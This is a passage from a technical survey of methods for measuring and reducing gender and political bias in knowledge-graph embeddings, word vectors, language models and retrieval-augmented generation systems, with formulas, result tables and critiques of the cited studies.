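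Das, Soni and colleagues avoided the update in their 2025 audit, AuditLP, and measured bias from the occupations a classifier could recover. They trained a separate embedding for each country or region. In TransE, they found a gap of four percentage points between men and women, which is small compared with the standard deviations of about 10 points in their results.

They also compared people aged 19 to 45 with people aged 60 to 90. TransE recovered 87% of true occupations for the younger group and 85% for the older one. It wrongly assigned an occupation to 19% of older people who did not hold it, compared with 15% of younger people. The paired update could not correct these differences directly because Wikidata records dates of birth, so the embedding has no vectors for "young" and "old" to move a person between.

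The main claim of Das, Soni and colleagues is that the pattern of biased occupations separates the Global North from the Global South. They counted how many of each country's occupations favored men, favored women or were neutral, and grouped the countries by these counts. With TransE, one group had an average GDP per person of about $45,000 and another about $12,000. The counts also depend on how many occupations Wikidata records for a country, so the groups may partly reflect Wikidata's coverage. With GeKC, New Zealand and Spain fell in the Global South group.

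Their findings for individual occupations are even less stable. They give one list of occupations that favor men in the North and women in the South, and another of occupations that do the reverse. For TransE, "businessperson", "physician" and "photographer" are on both lists, so the findings are weak evidence for correcting any of the three in a particular direction.

Measuring predictions lets us compare very different models. In *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) compared TransE, DistMult and RotatE with SimKGC, which processes descriptions of the entities with a language model. They used each model to predict people's occupations, then calculated precision (the share of its predictions that were correct) and recall (the share of true occupations it predicted).

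The three graph-only models had precision gaps between men and women of at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4 and 2 points for two versions of SimKGC. The graph-only gaps were small because those models were almost always wrong, with a precision of about 4% for either gender, while SimKGC reached between 45% and 51%. A paired update that damages the embedding could shrink the gap in the same way, so a smaller gap is evidence of success only if accuracy has held up. The test data were also limited, with 871 facts about men and 149 about women. SimKGC found more of the true occupations for women than for men, 41% against 32% in one version, even though it had far less data about women.

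## Fine-tuning word vectors and language models while preserving meaning

The paired update weakens a man's link to "banker", but it weakens his link to "baritone" even more, because its formula doesn't distinguish stereotypes from definitions. Researchers who fine-tune word vectors and language models have addressed this by adding terms to the training objective. Each term is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. One loss measures the unwanted association, others measure damage to information worth keeping, and weights set how much each counts.

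### Separating gendered words from stereotyped ones

The link between "beard" and men is part of the word's meaning, and a recommender system may need it. In *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) therefore tried to preserve the gender of 223 feminine and 223 masculine words, keep 1,031 neutral words neutral, and remove gender from the words for 166 stereotyped professions.

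They started from GloVe, a word-embedding model with the same purpose as word2vec. A neural network called the encoder, E, turns each GloVe vector w into a new vector, and a decoder, D, tries to rebuild w from it. Two small networks, C_f and C_m, estimate from the new vector how feminine and how masculine the word is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduces four losses:

| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
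|---|---|---|
| L_f | Σ (C_f(E(w)) − 1)² over feminine words, plus Σ C_f(E(w))² over all others | Keep feminine words feminine |
| L_m | The same with C_m and masculine words | Keep masculine words masculine |
| L_g | Σ (v_g·E(w))² over neutral words and stereotyped professions | Remove gender |
| L_r | Σ ‖D(E(w)) − w‖² over all words | Preserve meaning |

Here v_g is the gender direction, the average difference between the new vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she". The total is

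L = 0.0001 L_f + 0.0001 L_m + 0.0001 L_g + 1.0 L_r

The losses are on different scales, so these weights don't make meaning 10,000 times as important as gender. But Kaneko and Bollegala found that larger gender weights made the decoder's reconstructions worse.

The reconstruction loss also conflicts with removing gender. It applies to every word, including the stereotyped professions, so it favors an encoder that keeps enough information for the decoder to rebuild the original, biased vector for a word like "nurse".

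Their main bias test, SemBias, has 440 questions, each with four word pairs. The embedding's answer is the pair whose vector difference is most similar to that between "he" and "she". The correct pair differs in gender by definition, such as waiter–waitress. The other three are a stereotyped pair, such as doctor–nurse, and two unrelated pairs.

| Vectors | Definition | Stereotype | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
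| Original GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Reconstruction loss only | 82.7% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| All four losses | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

Passing the vectors through an encoder trained only for reconstruction produced nearly all the fall in stereotyped answers. Adding the three gender losses changed only about one more answer in 440.

The new vectors kept most of their meaning. Accuracy on a set of Google analogy questions fell from 70.3% to 69.9%, and on another set of grammatical analogies it fell from 53.8% to 51.3%. Kaneko and Bollegala warn that some tests of meaning give biased vectors higher scores. In one benchmark, for example, human raters put "sexy" closer to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy".

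### Moving a word away from its biased neighbors

A word can lose its own gender component and still sit among words that gender drew together. In GloVe, the 30 words nearest to "nurse" include "woman", "mother" and "housekeeper". Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, developed a method called RAN-Debias that also changes these neighborhoods. For each word vector w, it searches for a new vector w′ that minimizes

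F = 1/8 F_r + 6/8 F_a + 1/8 F_n

- Repulsion, F_r, is the average of |cos(w′, n)| over the word's biased neighbors n.
- Attraction, F_a, is |cos(w′, w) − 1| / 2, which grows as the word moves away from its original direction.
- Neutralization, F_n, is |cos(w′, g)|, where g is the gender direction.

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. A word counts as a biased neighbor of w if it is among the 100 words nearest to w and more than 5% of its similarity to w comes from gender.

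The weights discourage large movements. If the cosine between the new vector and the original falls from 1 to 0.9, the attraction term adds 6/8 × 0.05 = 0.0375 to the total. The move lowers the total only if the repulsion and neutralization terms, before weighting, together fall by more than 0.3.

Kumar and colleagues used dictionaries to decide which words should keep their gender. If both WordNet and the Oxford dictionary define a word with a term such as "man" or "girl", its vector stays as it is. They also protected names and a few other categories, for a total of 47,912 protected words, which left 274,724 to debias. The classification was right for 86% of 704 test words.

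After RAN-Debias, "woman" fell from 25th to 97th among the neighbors of "nurse", and "mother" fell from 27th to 144th, while "midwife" stayed second. A score for biased neighbors across the vocabulary fell from 0.038 to 0.006. Kaneko and Bollegala's vectors scored 0.048, slightly worse than the original GloVe. But the score uses the repulsion loss's definition of a biased neighbor, which favors RAN-Debias.

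A more independent test is coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. With GloVe vectors, a coreference system scored 76.2 when the pronoun matched the stereotype for an occupation and 46.0 when it did not. With RAN-Debias, the scores were 61.4 and 61.8. The system got better at sentences that went against the stereotype and worse, by about as much, at those that matched it. Its score on ordinary text barely changed, from 66.5 to 66.2, which suggests that with GloVe it had been using gender as a shortcut.

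Kumar and colleagues also left out one loss at a time. Removing repulsion raised the neighbor score from 0.006 to 0.015, while removing neutralization raised stereotyped answers on SemBias from 1.1% to 7.3%, so the two losses correct different problems.

Their scores on tests of meaning are mostly close to the original, but one improvement is suspicious. Accuracy on Google's grammatical analogies rose from 52.3% to 62.9%. Kaneko and Bollegala had measured 62.1% for undebiased GloVe vectors from the same Wikipedia data, so the difference probably comes from the testing rather than the debiasing.

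### Language models with a different vector in every sentence

GloVe has one vector for "nurse". BERT and similar language models produce a different one in every sentence, and at every layer of the network, so there is no single vector to correct. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tuned the network itself with two losses:

L_i = Σ (v_i(a)·E_i(t, x))²

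L_reg = Σ ‖E_i(w, x) − E_i,original(w, x)‖²

E_i(t, x) is the vector that layer i produces for a target word t, such as "doctor", in sentence x. v_i(a) is the average vector for a gendered word a, such as "she", over the sentences containing it. L_i is zero when the vectors for every target word are orthogonal (at right angles) to the average vector for every gendered word. L_reg measures how far the network has moved from the original model, using all the words in sentences that contain a gendered word. The total loss is 0.2 L_i + 0.8 L_reg.

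Orthogonality is a stricter requirement than the zero attribute gap that the paired update aims for. Suppose "he" is (1, 0.4) and "she" is (−1, 0.4). A profession at (0, 0.5) has a dot product of 0.2 with each, so its attribute gap is zero and the paired update would stop. The orthogonality loss would keep changing the profession's vector until both dot products were zero, which in this example happens only at (0, 0).

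Kaneko and Bollegala tested five models. They measured bias with SEAT, using three gender tests in which a score of zero means no measured association. The accuracy columns show the average score on five language tasks. As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning with target and attribute words chosen at random from the combined lists.

| Model | SEAT before | SEAT after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy, random words |
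|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04, 0.18, 0.81 | 0.68, −0.09, 0.60 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21, 1.34, 1.01 | 0.51, 0.15, 0.02 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.30, 0.48, 1.12 | 0.16, 0.02, 0.18 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26, 0.31, 0.74 | 0.70, −0.83, −0.66 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16, 0.46, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.10, 0.15 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about 12 points of accuracy, despite the heavy weight on staying close to the original. The random words lowered accuracy just as much, so removing gender was probably not the cause. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning. In DistilBERT, two of the SEAT scores crossed zero. One ended up almost as far from zero as it had started, and the other more than twice as far.

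The control also casts doubt on some of the bias results. In RoBERTa, random words reduced two of the three SEAT scores from 1.34 to 0.40 and from 1.01 to 0.39. In another test, BERT compared sentences about an occupation with sentences about a man or woman, where the correct answer is that neither follows from the other. Its average probability for that answer rose from 82.3% to 87.8% after debiasing, but random words also raised it, to 85.8%.

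Another way to protect meaning is through the training data. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models on sentences with altered gender words, after adding context and filtering the results to keep the text natural.

### Learning a gender feature from gradients

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) used a method closer to the paired update. They took sentences in which a name determines a missing pronoun, such as "she" for Alice. For each sentence, they calculated one gradient for the correct pronoun and another for the opposite one, then took the difference. As in the paired update, whatever the two gradients share cancels out. But these gradients cover all of the language model's weights except those in its final prediction layer, rather than just one person's vector.

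A small network then learns to predict this difference from the correct pronoun's gradient, ∇₊. It has to pass the information through a single number, h:

h = tanh(W_e·∇₊ + b_e)

dec(h) = h W_d + b_d

The function tanh keeps h between −1 and 1. After training, sentences about one gender give values near 1, sentences about the other give values near −1, and unrelated words mostly fall near 0. To change the language model, Drechsel and Herbold add a multiple of the decoded difference to its weights W:

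W′ = W + α dec(h)

The signs of α and h determine whether the model becomes more female or more male. No term in the formula protects the model's other abilities, so Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of α and h and picked the one that best combined good language modeling with balanced probabilities for "he" and "she". They also picked a strongly female and a strongly male version.

The comparison covered seven models and scored each method by its average rank on two bias benchmarks, where 1 is best. The balanced version scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 for the unmodified models and 0.67 for INLP, a projection method. Combining GRADIEND with INLP gave the best result, 0.88. The balanced version's average score did not change on one set of language tasks and fell by 0.6 points on a harder set.

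The deliberately female and male versions scored 0.36 and 0.32, so they also counted as less biased than the unmodified models. A model pushed strongly toward one gender should not count as debiased, so these benchmarks are a poor guide to whether an update has gone too far.

The method worked less well for race and religion. The best version for race lowered a language-modeling score by 5.5 points, and none of the methods compared improved SEAT results by a statistically significant amount for either attribute. Drechsel and Herbold partly blame less carefully controlled data, in which "Christian" could be a name and "black" a color.

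*The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) reports that the feature for English "he" and "she" sometimes overlaps with masculine and feminine grammatical gender in German. Debiasing English pronouns in a multilingual model could therefore also interfere with its German grammar.

### Choosing a target other than zero

All these methods treat equal association as the goal. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) lets the user choose the target. Shrestha and Srinivasan tested both an equal split and the real proportions of men and women in 225 US professions. They filled sentence templates with professions and 11 pairs of gendered words, then converted the model's scores into percentages of men and women for each profession.

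They measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For one profession, their version is

D = ½ Σ p_target × ln(p_target / p_model)

where the sum runs over male and female. Dental assistants are 92% women, so a model that gives 50% has a divergence of about 0.21 from the real proportions and zero from an equal split.

Fine-tuning minimizes this divergence. For real proportions in BERT-type models, the researchers added a loss for predicting hidden words to preserve language ability. They also adjusted the weights during training so that male-dominated professions, which started furthest from the target, would not dominate. The table shows results for professions and templates held out of training. The last column gives the increase in prediction loss (BERT) or perplexity (Llama) on separate text, where a larger increase means worse language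 modeling.

| Model | Target | Divergence before | Divergence after | Language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Equal | 0.096 | 0.0004 | 4.7% worse |
| BERT-base | Real proportions | 0.136 | 0.045 | 10.0% worse |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Real proportions | 0.123 | 0.057 | 6.1% worse |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Real proportions | 0.118 | 0.051 | 4.2% worse |

The equal target is easier because the answer is the same for every profession. To match real proportions, the model must infer the balance for professions it did not see during fine-tuning. In BERT-base, female-dominated professions hardly improved, from 0.040 to 0.039. The elaborate weighting added little. A simple average over professions, without the extra language loss, reduced BERT-base's divergence by 65%, compared with 67%, and did less damage to language modeling.

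An older method, AttenD, removed 99.7% of BERT-base's divergence from an equal split, but the model's prediction loss rose from 0.474 to 10.8.

Shrestha and Srinivasan found almost no bias in the Llama models when the target was an equal split, with a divergence of 0.0008 for the 8B model. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) had the same model generate 100 responses for each occupation and found substantial bias. For US occupations, the share of men differed from half by an average of 36 percentage points. The generated text is probably better evidence, because the template measure scores whole sentences, and one gendered word may change such a score very little.

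Jiang and colleagues added a marker for each gender to the model's vocabulary. A KL loss trains the model to choose the markers in the target proportions, and a second loss trains it to write text that matches the chosen marker. This reduced the 8B model's average error from 36 points to 9 when the target was an equal split, and from 13 to 11 when the target was the real proportions. The test used new prompts but the same 39 occupations as training.

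Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced examples did even better for the equal split in that model, with an error of 5 points. Across four models and two countries, the markers beat it in only four of eight comparisons for equal gender targets, but in seven of eight for real proportions. Direct preference optimization, a common technique that trains a model to prefer one response over another, had an error of 50 points on the equal targets in every case, which means that all the responses about an occupation had the same gender.

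Checking which way a model is already biased helps in choosing a target. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favored female and Black candidates and penalized disabled ones. Fine-tuning those models to correct the usual bias against women would widen the gender gap in their decisions.

### Whether gender leaves the model

A model with balanced outputs may still encode the association. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used probes to measure how easily gender could be extracted from 396,347 biographies at each layer of several encoder models. The signal weakened through the earlier layers, then grew again, peaking in the last.

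Their measure, compression, is higher when a probe can extract gender more easily. It was 23.1 in the last layer of BERT-large. Balancing the gendered words in the text during the original training reduced it to 12.0, but doing so afterward reduced it only to 20.3. Kaneko and Bollegala's 2021 method improved scores on two of three bias benchmarks for BERT-base and all three for RoBERTa, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found it ineffective at removing gender from the embeddings.

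That verdict is a little harsh, because the 2021 method deliberately preserves the vectors in sentences that contain gendered words, and biographies usually call their subject "he" or "she". A probe that finds gender in the biographies may be detecting information that the method was meant to keep. The result is still a reason for caution if gender must be unrecoverable.

Fine-tuning for a task had a larger effect. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the models to predict occupations from the biographies, gender became much harder to extract, especially from the last layers. They suggest that any remaining bias may lie in the classifier added on top, where debiasing the embeddings would not remove it.

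Gender is hard to remove partly because it is spread across coordinates. In the BERT model examined in *Is She Even Relevant?*, a probe could identify gender with over 77% accuracy from a single coordinate. Without that coordinate, a probe using all the others was still over 92% accurate.

Newer models can also have internal associations that don't appear in their outputs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected how several models internally represented a user's expertise, even where tests of the outputs found no disparity. Altering that representation changed the models' answers in a question-answering task and a hiring task, so the hidden association can affect behavior.

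*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that describe images. The models generally wrote "a person" when shown a worker whose gender was not visible, but their internal associations were still gendered. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the internal association was female while the output was male. According to the paper, such associations may resurface with different prompts, unclear images or further fine-tuning.

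## Fine-tuning a text-retrieval model past neutral

Fine-tuning a language model can damage its general abilities, as it did with RoBERTa. If the model answers from documents found by a search, another option is to leave the model unchanged and change which documents it is given. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the search model towards documents about women and away from documents about men. For all six of their main language models, the answers became balanced only when the search model favored women.

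### Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step to a language model. An embedding model turns each question, and each document in a collection called the corpus, into a vector. The system finds the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's vector and passes them to the language model with the question.

Kim and colleagues used the simplest version, in which the language model receives only the closest document. When they asked who led a movement for civil rights, the original embedding model retrieved a text about Martin Luther King Jr., and the language model Llama 405B gave his name. After fine-tuning, the embedding model retrieved a text about Rosa Parks, and Llama gave her name. Both answers are correct, so a user who saw only one would not notice a bias.

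The researchers chose to fine-tune the embedding model partly because it is small. GTE-base has 109 million weights, compared with 405 billion in the largest language model they tested, and each training run took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Removing documents from the corpus would also have changed the balance, but it would have lost the knowledge in them.

Their gender test has 145 questions that either a man or a woman could correctly answer. Their political test has 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. One formula measures bias throughout:

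b = (1/|S|) Σ (b₁(s) − b₂(s))

For each item s in the set S, b₁ is 1 if the item concerns a woman (or a conservative view) and 0 otherwise, and b₂ is defined the same way for men (or liberal views). The score ranges from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women), and 0 means balance. The embedding model's bias, E, is the score of the retrieved documents. The language model's own bias, L, is the score of the answers it gives without a document, and the whole system's bias, R, is the score of the answers given with one.

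Before fine-tuning, E was −0.25 for gender, and R ranged from −0.51 to −0.66 across the six language models. The political figures for E are less certain because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the documents' political leaning. It agreed with human raters 60% of the time, although the raters agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

### The contrastive loss

To collect training documents, Kim and colleagues searched with each of 172 training questions, then searched again with versions that asked for a female or a male name. GPT-4o-mini sorted the results. Documents about women became positives, d⁺, and documents about men became negatives, d⁻. The loss for question q is

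Loss = −log [A / (A + B)]

A = Σ exp(cos(q, d⁺) / τ)

B = Σ exp(cos(q, d⁻) / τ)

The sums run over the question's positive and negative documents, and training minimizes the average loss over all questions. The fraction A / (A + B) is the positives' share of the total similarity. Increasing it moves the question closer to documents about women and further from documents about men. For politics, conservative documents are the positives and liberal ones the negatives.

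The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar documents, and the paper gives its value as 50. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so dividing them by 50 leaves every exponential close to 1. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that the loss then changes almost in proportion to the average cosine with the negatives minus the average cosine with the positives. Minimizing this loss is therefore very close to applying the paired update, and it also has no built-in stopping point at neutral.

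The side effects are harder to predict, however. Training changes the network that produces the vectors for every question and document, not just one person's vector, so there is no simple formula for what else will change, and the only way to find out is to test the new model.

### Two ways of limiting the damage

Kim and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the embedding model useful. One was to train only its last one, two, three or four linear layers, which leaves the earlier processing of the text as it was. The other, WiSE-FT, trains the whole network and then averages each weight with its original value:

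θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_original + λ θ_fine-tuned

If a weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after, averaging with λ = 0.3 gives 0.23. The experiments used λ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Changing λ adjusts the strength of the correction after training, much as the step size α does in the paired update, but a network's outputs need not change in proportion to λ.

Ordinary full fine-tuning brought the number of variants to ten. Training each with every combination of two learning rates and three training lengths produced 60 embedding models per task.

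On a small validation corpus, the gender bias of these models ranged from the original model's −0.52 (not −0.25, because the corpus is different) to 1.00, where every retrieved document was about a woman. To check for damage, Kim and colleagues connected the embedding models to Llama 8B and measured its accuracy on general questions about Wikipedia articles. Light fine-tuning with either safeguard reversed the bias with hardly any loss of accuracy, and larger losses came only when training pushed the bias further.

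### Why a neutral search model is not enough

For each task, Kim and colleagues took 20 of the 60 embedding models, spread evenly over the range of bias, and connected each to six language models. In every case, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line with the embedding model's bias:

R = s·E + L + ε

The sensitivity, s, is how much the answers change when the documents change. At s = 1, a shift in the documents passes fully into the answers, and at s = 0 it has no effect. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as irrelevant or poor documents. Setting R to zero gives the best bias for the embedding model:

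E* = −(L + ε) / s

If the language model favors men even with balanced documents, L + ε is negative and E* is positive, so the documents have to favor women to compensate.

Kim and colleagues' tables give the values of E* but not the slopes. The slopes can be estimated from a line through two published points, though this calculation is not in the paper. For gender with Llama 8B, the original embedding model has E = −0.25 and R = −0.62, and the best one has E = 0.38 and R = 0. The slope is 0.62 / 0.63 = 0.98. At E = 0, the line gives R = −0.98 × 0.38 = −0.37, so a neutral embedding model would remove only about two-fifths of the system's bias.

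The table repeats the calculation for all six language models. The slopes are rough because each is calculated from two points instead of all 20 embedding models.

| Language model | Best E, gender | Estimated s, gender | Best E, politics | Estimated s, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Llama 405B | 0.32 | 1.12 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
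| Gemma 9B | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.38 | 0.83 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

For gender, the embedding model has to go well past neutral with every language model, but for politics it does not always have to. The best value for politics is almost neutral with Llama 405B and still on the liberal side with Gemma 27B.

The estimates also show that ε is more than noise. Without documents, Llama 405B has a political bias of −0.81. With balanced documents, the line gives a bias of −0.04, so ε is about 0.77, nearly as large as L in magnitude. A developer who calculated E* from the language model's bias alone would overcorrect badly.

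One possible explanation is that the language model follows the document on some questions and its own bias on the rest, which would give R = s·E + (1 − s)·L. For politics, this formula comes within 0.1 of the estimated bias at E = 0 for all six models. For gender, it predicts a bias near zero, but the estimates range from −0.30 to −0.40. Perhaps many documents counted as neutral mention both men and women, or nobody, so the language model has to choose which name to give.

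### When the language model resists

The method depends on a language model whose answers follow the retrieved documents. All six models did so for gender. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because safety training had targeted stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, not the choice of famous names. For politics, the models varied. On a question about renewable energy, the fine-tuned embedding model retrieved a Republican text in favor of free markets. Llama 8B switched to the conservative answer, but Gemma 9B kept the liberal one.

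Weak sensitivity can make balance impossible. E must lie between −1 and 1, so a solution exists only if |L + ε| ≤ |s|. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen 2 7B, which has a strong political leaning and low sensitivity, could not reach zero with any embedding model. Gemma 27B is almost as insensitive, with an estimated slope of 0.10, but its answers started at −0.02, so it needs little correction.

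A strongly biased model can still be sensitive to the documents it is given. Mistral's political bias without documents was −0.81, compared with −0.14 for Gemma 9B, yet Mistral's output followed its documents more closely. Bias and sensitivity therefore both need to be measured.

Kim and colleagues thought sensitivity might also depend on the prompt and suggested rewording it to make a resistant model follow its documents, but they did not test this. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect an effect. It reports that retrieval lowered measured social bias under ordinary prompts, but asking the model to reason step by step raised it. The study did not estimate s, so it cannot show whether the documents' influence changed or the model's own leaning did.

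### Compared with projection and sampling

Kim and colleagues also tried two methods that leave the embedding model's weights unchanged. They called one of them projection, but it strengthens a component of the question's vector instead of removing it. If p is the vector for the word "female", the new question vector is

q_α = q − c p + α c p, where c = (q·p) / ‖p‖²

The term c p is the part of the question's vector that lies along p. At α = 1 the question is unchanged, and at α = 0 this part disappears, which is projection in the usual sense. Kim and colleagues raised α as high as 3, which pulled questions towards documents about women. For politics, p was the vector for "republican".

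For gender, this also balanced the answers, and R again increased linearly with E. For politics, only the answers of Llama 70B and 405B followed the documents closely.

The two methods differed much more in their side effects. For each language model, the table shows how well the embedding models ranked documents on seven general search tasks from the BEIR benchmark after being adjusted to give balanced answers with that language model. The measure, NDCG@1, is higher when the top document is more relevant. The original embedding model scored 0.526.

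| Language model | Gender, fine-tuned | Gender, projection | Politics, fine-tuned | Politics, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.519 | 0.419 | 0.481 | 0.422 |
| Llama 70B | 0.528 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 0.458 |
| Llama 405B | 0.528 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.499 | 0.422 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.526 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.519 | 0.380 | 0.486 | 0.369 |

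For gender, fine-tuning barely lowered the score, while projection lowered it by at least a fifth. For politics, Kim and colleagues call the loss from fine-tuning minimal, but it was about 9% for Llama 8B. Projection still did worse with every language model.

Projection's loss may come partly from how Kim and colleagues applied it. They changed every query in the benchmark, including medical and financial queries that have nothing to do with gender. Changing only the relevant queries would avoid much of the damage, but they point out that someone would first have to identify them. They also used the vector for "female" alone. Subtracting the vector for "male" from it would have canceled what the two words share, as the paired update does.

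The benchmark also favors fine-tuning because it leaves out one kind of error that fine-tuning could cause. Its tasks cover subjects such as scientific claims, finance and duplicate questions, so they don't test whether a search for a particular man now returns a woman in the same field. That error would be similar to the baritone's correct profession falling in the ranking.

The other method, sampling, picks at random from the three or eight closest documents, with a higher probability for closer ones. It barely changed the bias, because most of those documents were about men too. Even perfect sampling could only make the documents neutral, which is not enough for gender.

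### Changing the corpus or reusing the model

An embedding model's bias depends partly on the documents available to it. To test this, Kim and colleagues built a balanced corpus of 352 documents for gender and another of 2,564 for politics, then varied the balance. The embedding model that worked best with a balanced corpus still worked after small shifts. With a heavily overtrained model, the relation between the corpus and the answers was no longer linear. The relation between E and R also held on other corpora and with a second embedding model, E5-base-v2, although the sensitivities changed.

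Kim and colleagues give no method for finding the best embedding model before deployment. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that Kim and colleagues identified the unbiased setting on the test questions themselves. The values of E* therefore show that a balance point exists, but not that a developer could reach it on new questions. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the model on separate questions that resemble those users will ask, with a language model of similar sensitivity.

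A deliberately skewed embedding model can also mislead anyone who reuses it. At E = 0.38, if each retrieved document were about either a man or a woman, 69% would be about women. That compensates for Llama 8B's bias toward men, but an ordinary search engine has no such bias to offset, so its users would see the skew.

Replacing the language model can cause the same problem. Based on the estimated slopes, the political embedding model that balances Llama 8B would give Llama 405B a bias of about 1.00 × (0.40 − 0.04) = 0.36 towards conservative answers, compared with the original bias of 0.47 towards liberal ones. For gender, the same replacement would leave a bias of only about 0.07, because the two best values are close.

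Kim and colleagues reply that developers usually keep the parts of a system fixed and can choose an embedding model for each case. This is reasonable for one well-documented system, but every change of language model then requires a new test. A shared embedding model should be labeled with the language model whose bias it was meant to offset.

### Controlling the documents without fine-tuning

In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues later got the same effect by choosing among retrieved documents. They split a political corpus into liberal and conservative halves, retrieved the best document from each, and picked one at random with a set probability. Choosing the conservative document 69% of the time gives an average E of exactly 0.38, with no training. They found the same straight-line relation in four language models. They argue that fine-tuning takes more resources and makes the bias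 harder to control, but their method needs a group label for every document.

Most systems give the language model several documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore gave each position in the list its own weight:

R = Σ w_p E_p + L + ε

Here E_p is the bias of the documents in position p, and w_p is how strongly the language model responds to that position. With two documents, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in gender bias for all four models. With five documents, it explained at least 97% for Llama but only 40% for Gemma, which often refused to answer.

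Their algorithm, FARO, uses these weights to pick the most relevant documents that should keep R between −0.1 and 0.1. The measured bias fell within that range in 17 of 24 settings. With two documents, Llama's gender bias went from −0.80 to 0.02, and relevance fell to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant documents available and 0 means the least relevant of 20 candidates. Gemma's political bias was outside the range in all three settings. *Fair RAG* (2026) adjusts the language model's output scores as well as the ranking, also without retraining.

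All these methods aim for balance across a whole set of questions, which can hide opposite biases within the set. Park and colleagues found that one system favored women on questions about human rights and men on questions about actors and filmmakers. Across five topics, the average difference was −0.0004, but the average absolute difference was 0.0175. Pushing every question towards women would worsen the bias on human rights questions.

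The bias in the retrieved documents also did not reliably predict the direction of the bias in the answers. The search was better at finding the woman's article than the man's on eight of nine topics, yet the system's answers favored the man on four topics. Making the search neutral on each topic would not have removed the bias in the answers.

Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the reranker, a model that reorders documents after the first search. For each topic, they measured which gender the answers favored, then trained the reranker to raise documents that led the language model to name the other gender's candidate and lower those that did not. A second loss kept the scores near their original values. This reduced the average size of the gender difference by 51% on the training dataset and by 40% on another, without lowering accuracy. A single reranker for all topics did less well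 because it learned to shift answers in the direction that most topics needed.

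## Removing the attribute by projection

Projection removes a vector's component along a chosen direction. It is one of the oldest methods for debiasing embeddings, and researchers have studied its failures more closely than those of the paired update. Many of projection's failures also affect the paired update, because the two methods are almost the same operation in the simplest knowledge-graph models.

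### Hard debiasing of word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed a method now known as hard debiasing. It starts from ten word pairs that differ mainly in gender, such as she–he, mother–father and Mary–John. The differences between the paired vectors are not parallel, partly because words have other meanings, as when people "man" a station. The method therefore uses the first principal component of the ten differences, the direction that accounts for most of their variation. This component, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction g.

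The next step, neutralizing, subtracts each neutral word's component along g:

w′ = w − (w·g) g

The method then rescales the result to length 1. Words such as "brother" and "queen" keep their gender. To separate them from neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to choose 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of word2vec's three million entries. The classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63 in testing, so the list probably contains a fair number of mistakes.

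After neutralizing, "babysit" can still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ outside the gender direction. Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0), "grandfather" is (0.6, 0.8), "grandmother" is (−0.28, 0.96) and "babysit", after neutralizing, is (0, 1). The dot product of "babysit" is 0.96 with "grandmother" but 0.80 with "grandfather". A final step, equalizing, averages the pair's components outside the gender direction (0.88 here) and gives the two words opposite gender components of equal size. They become (0.47, 0.88) and (−0.47, 0.88), which makes "babysit" equally close to both.

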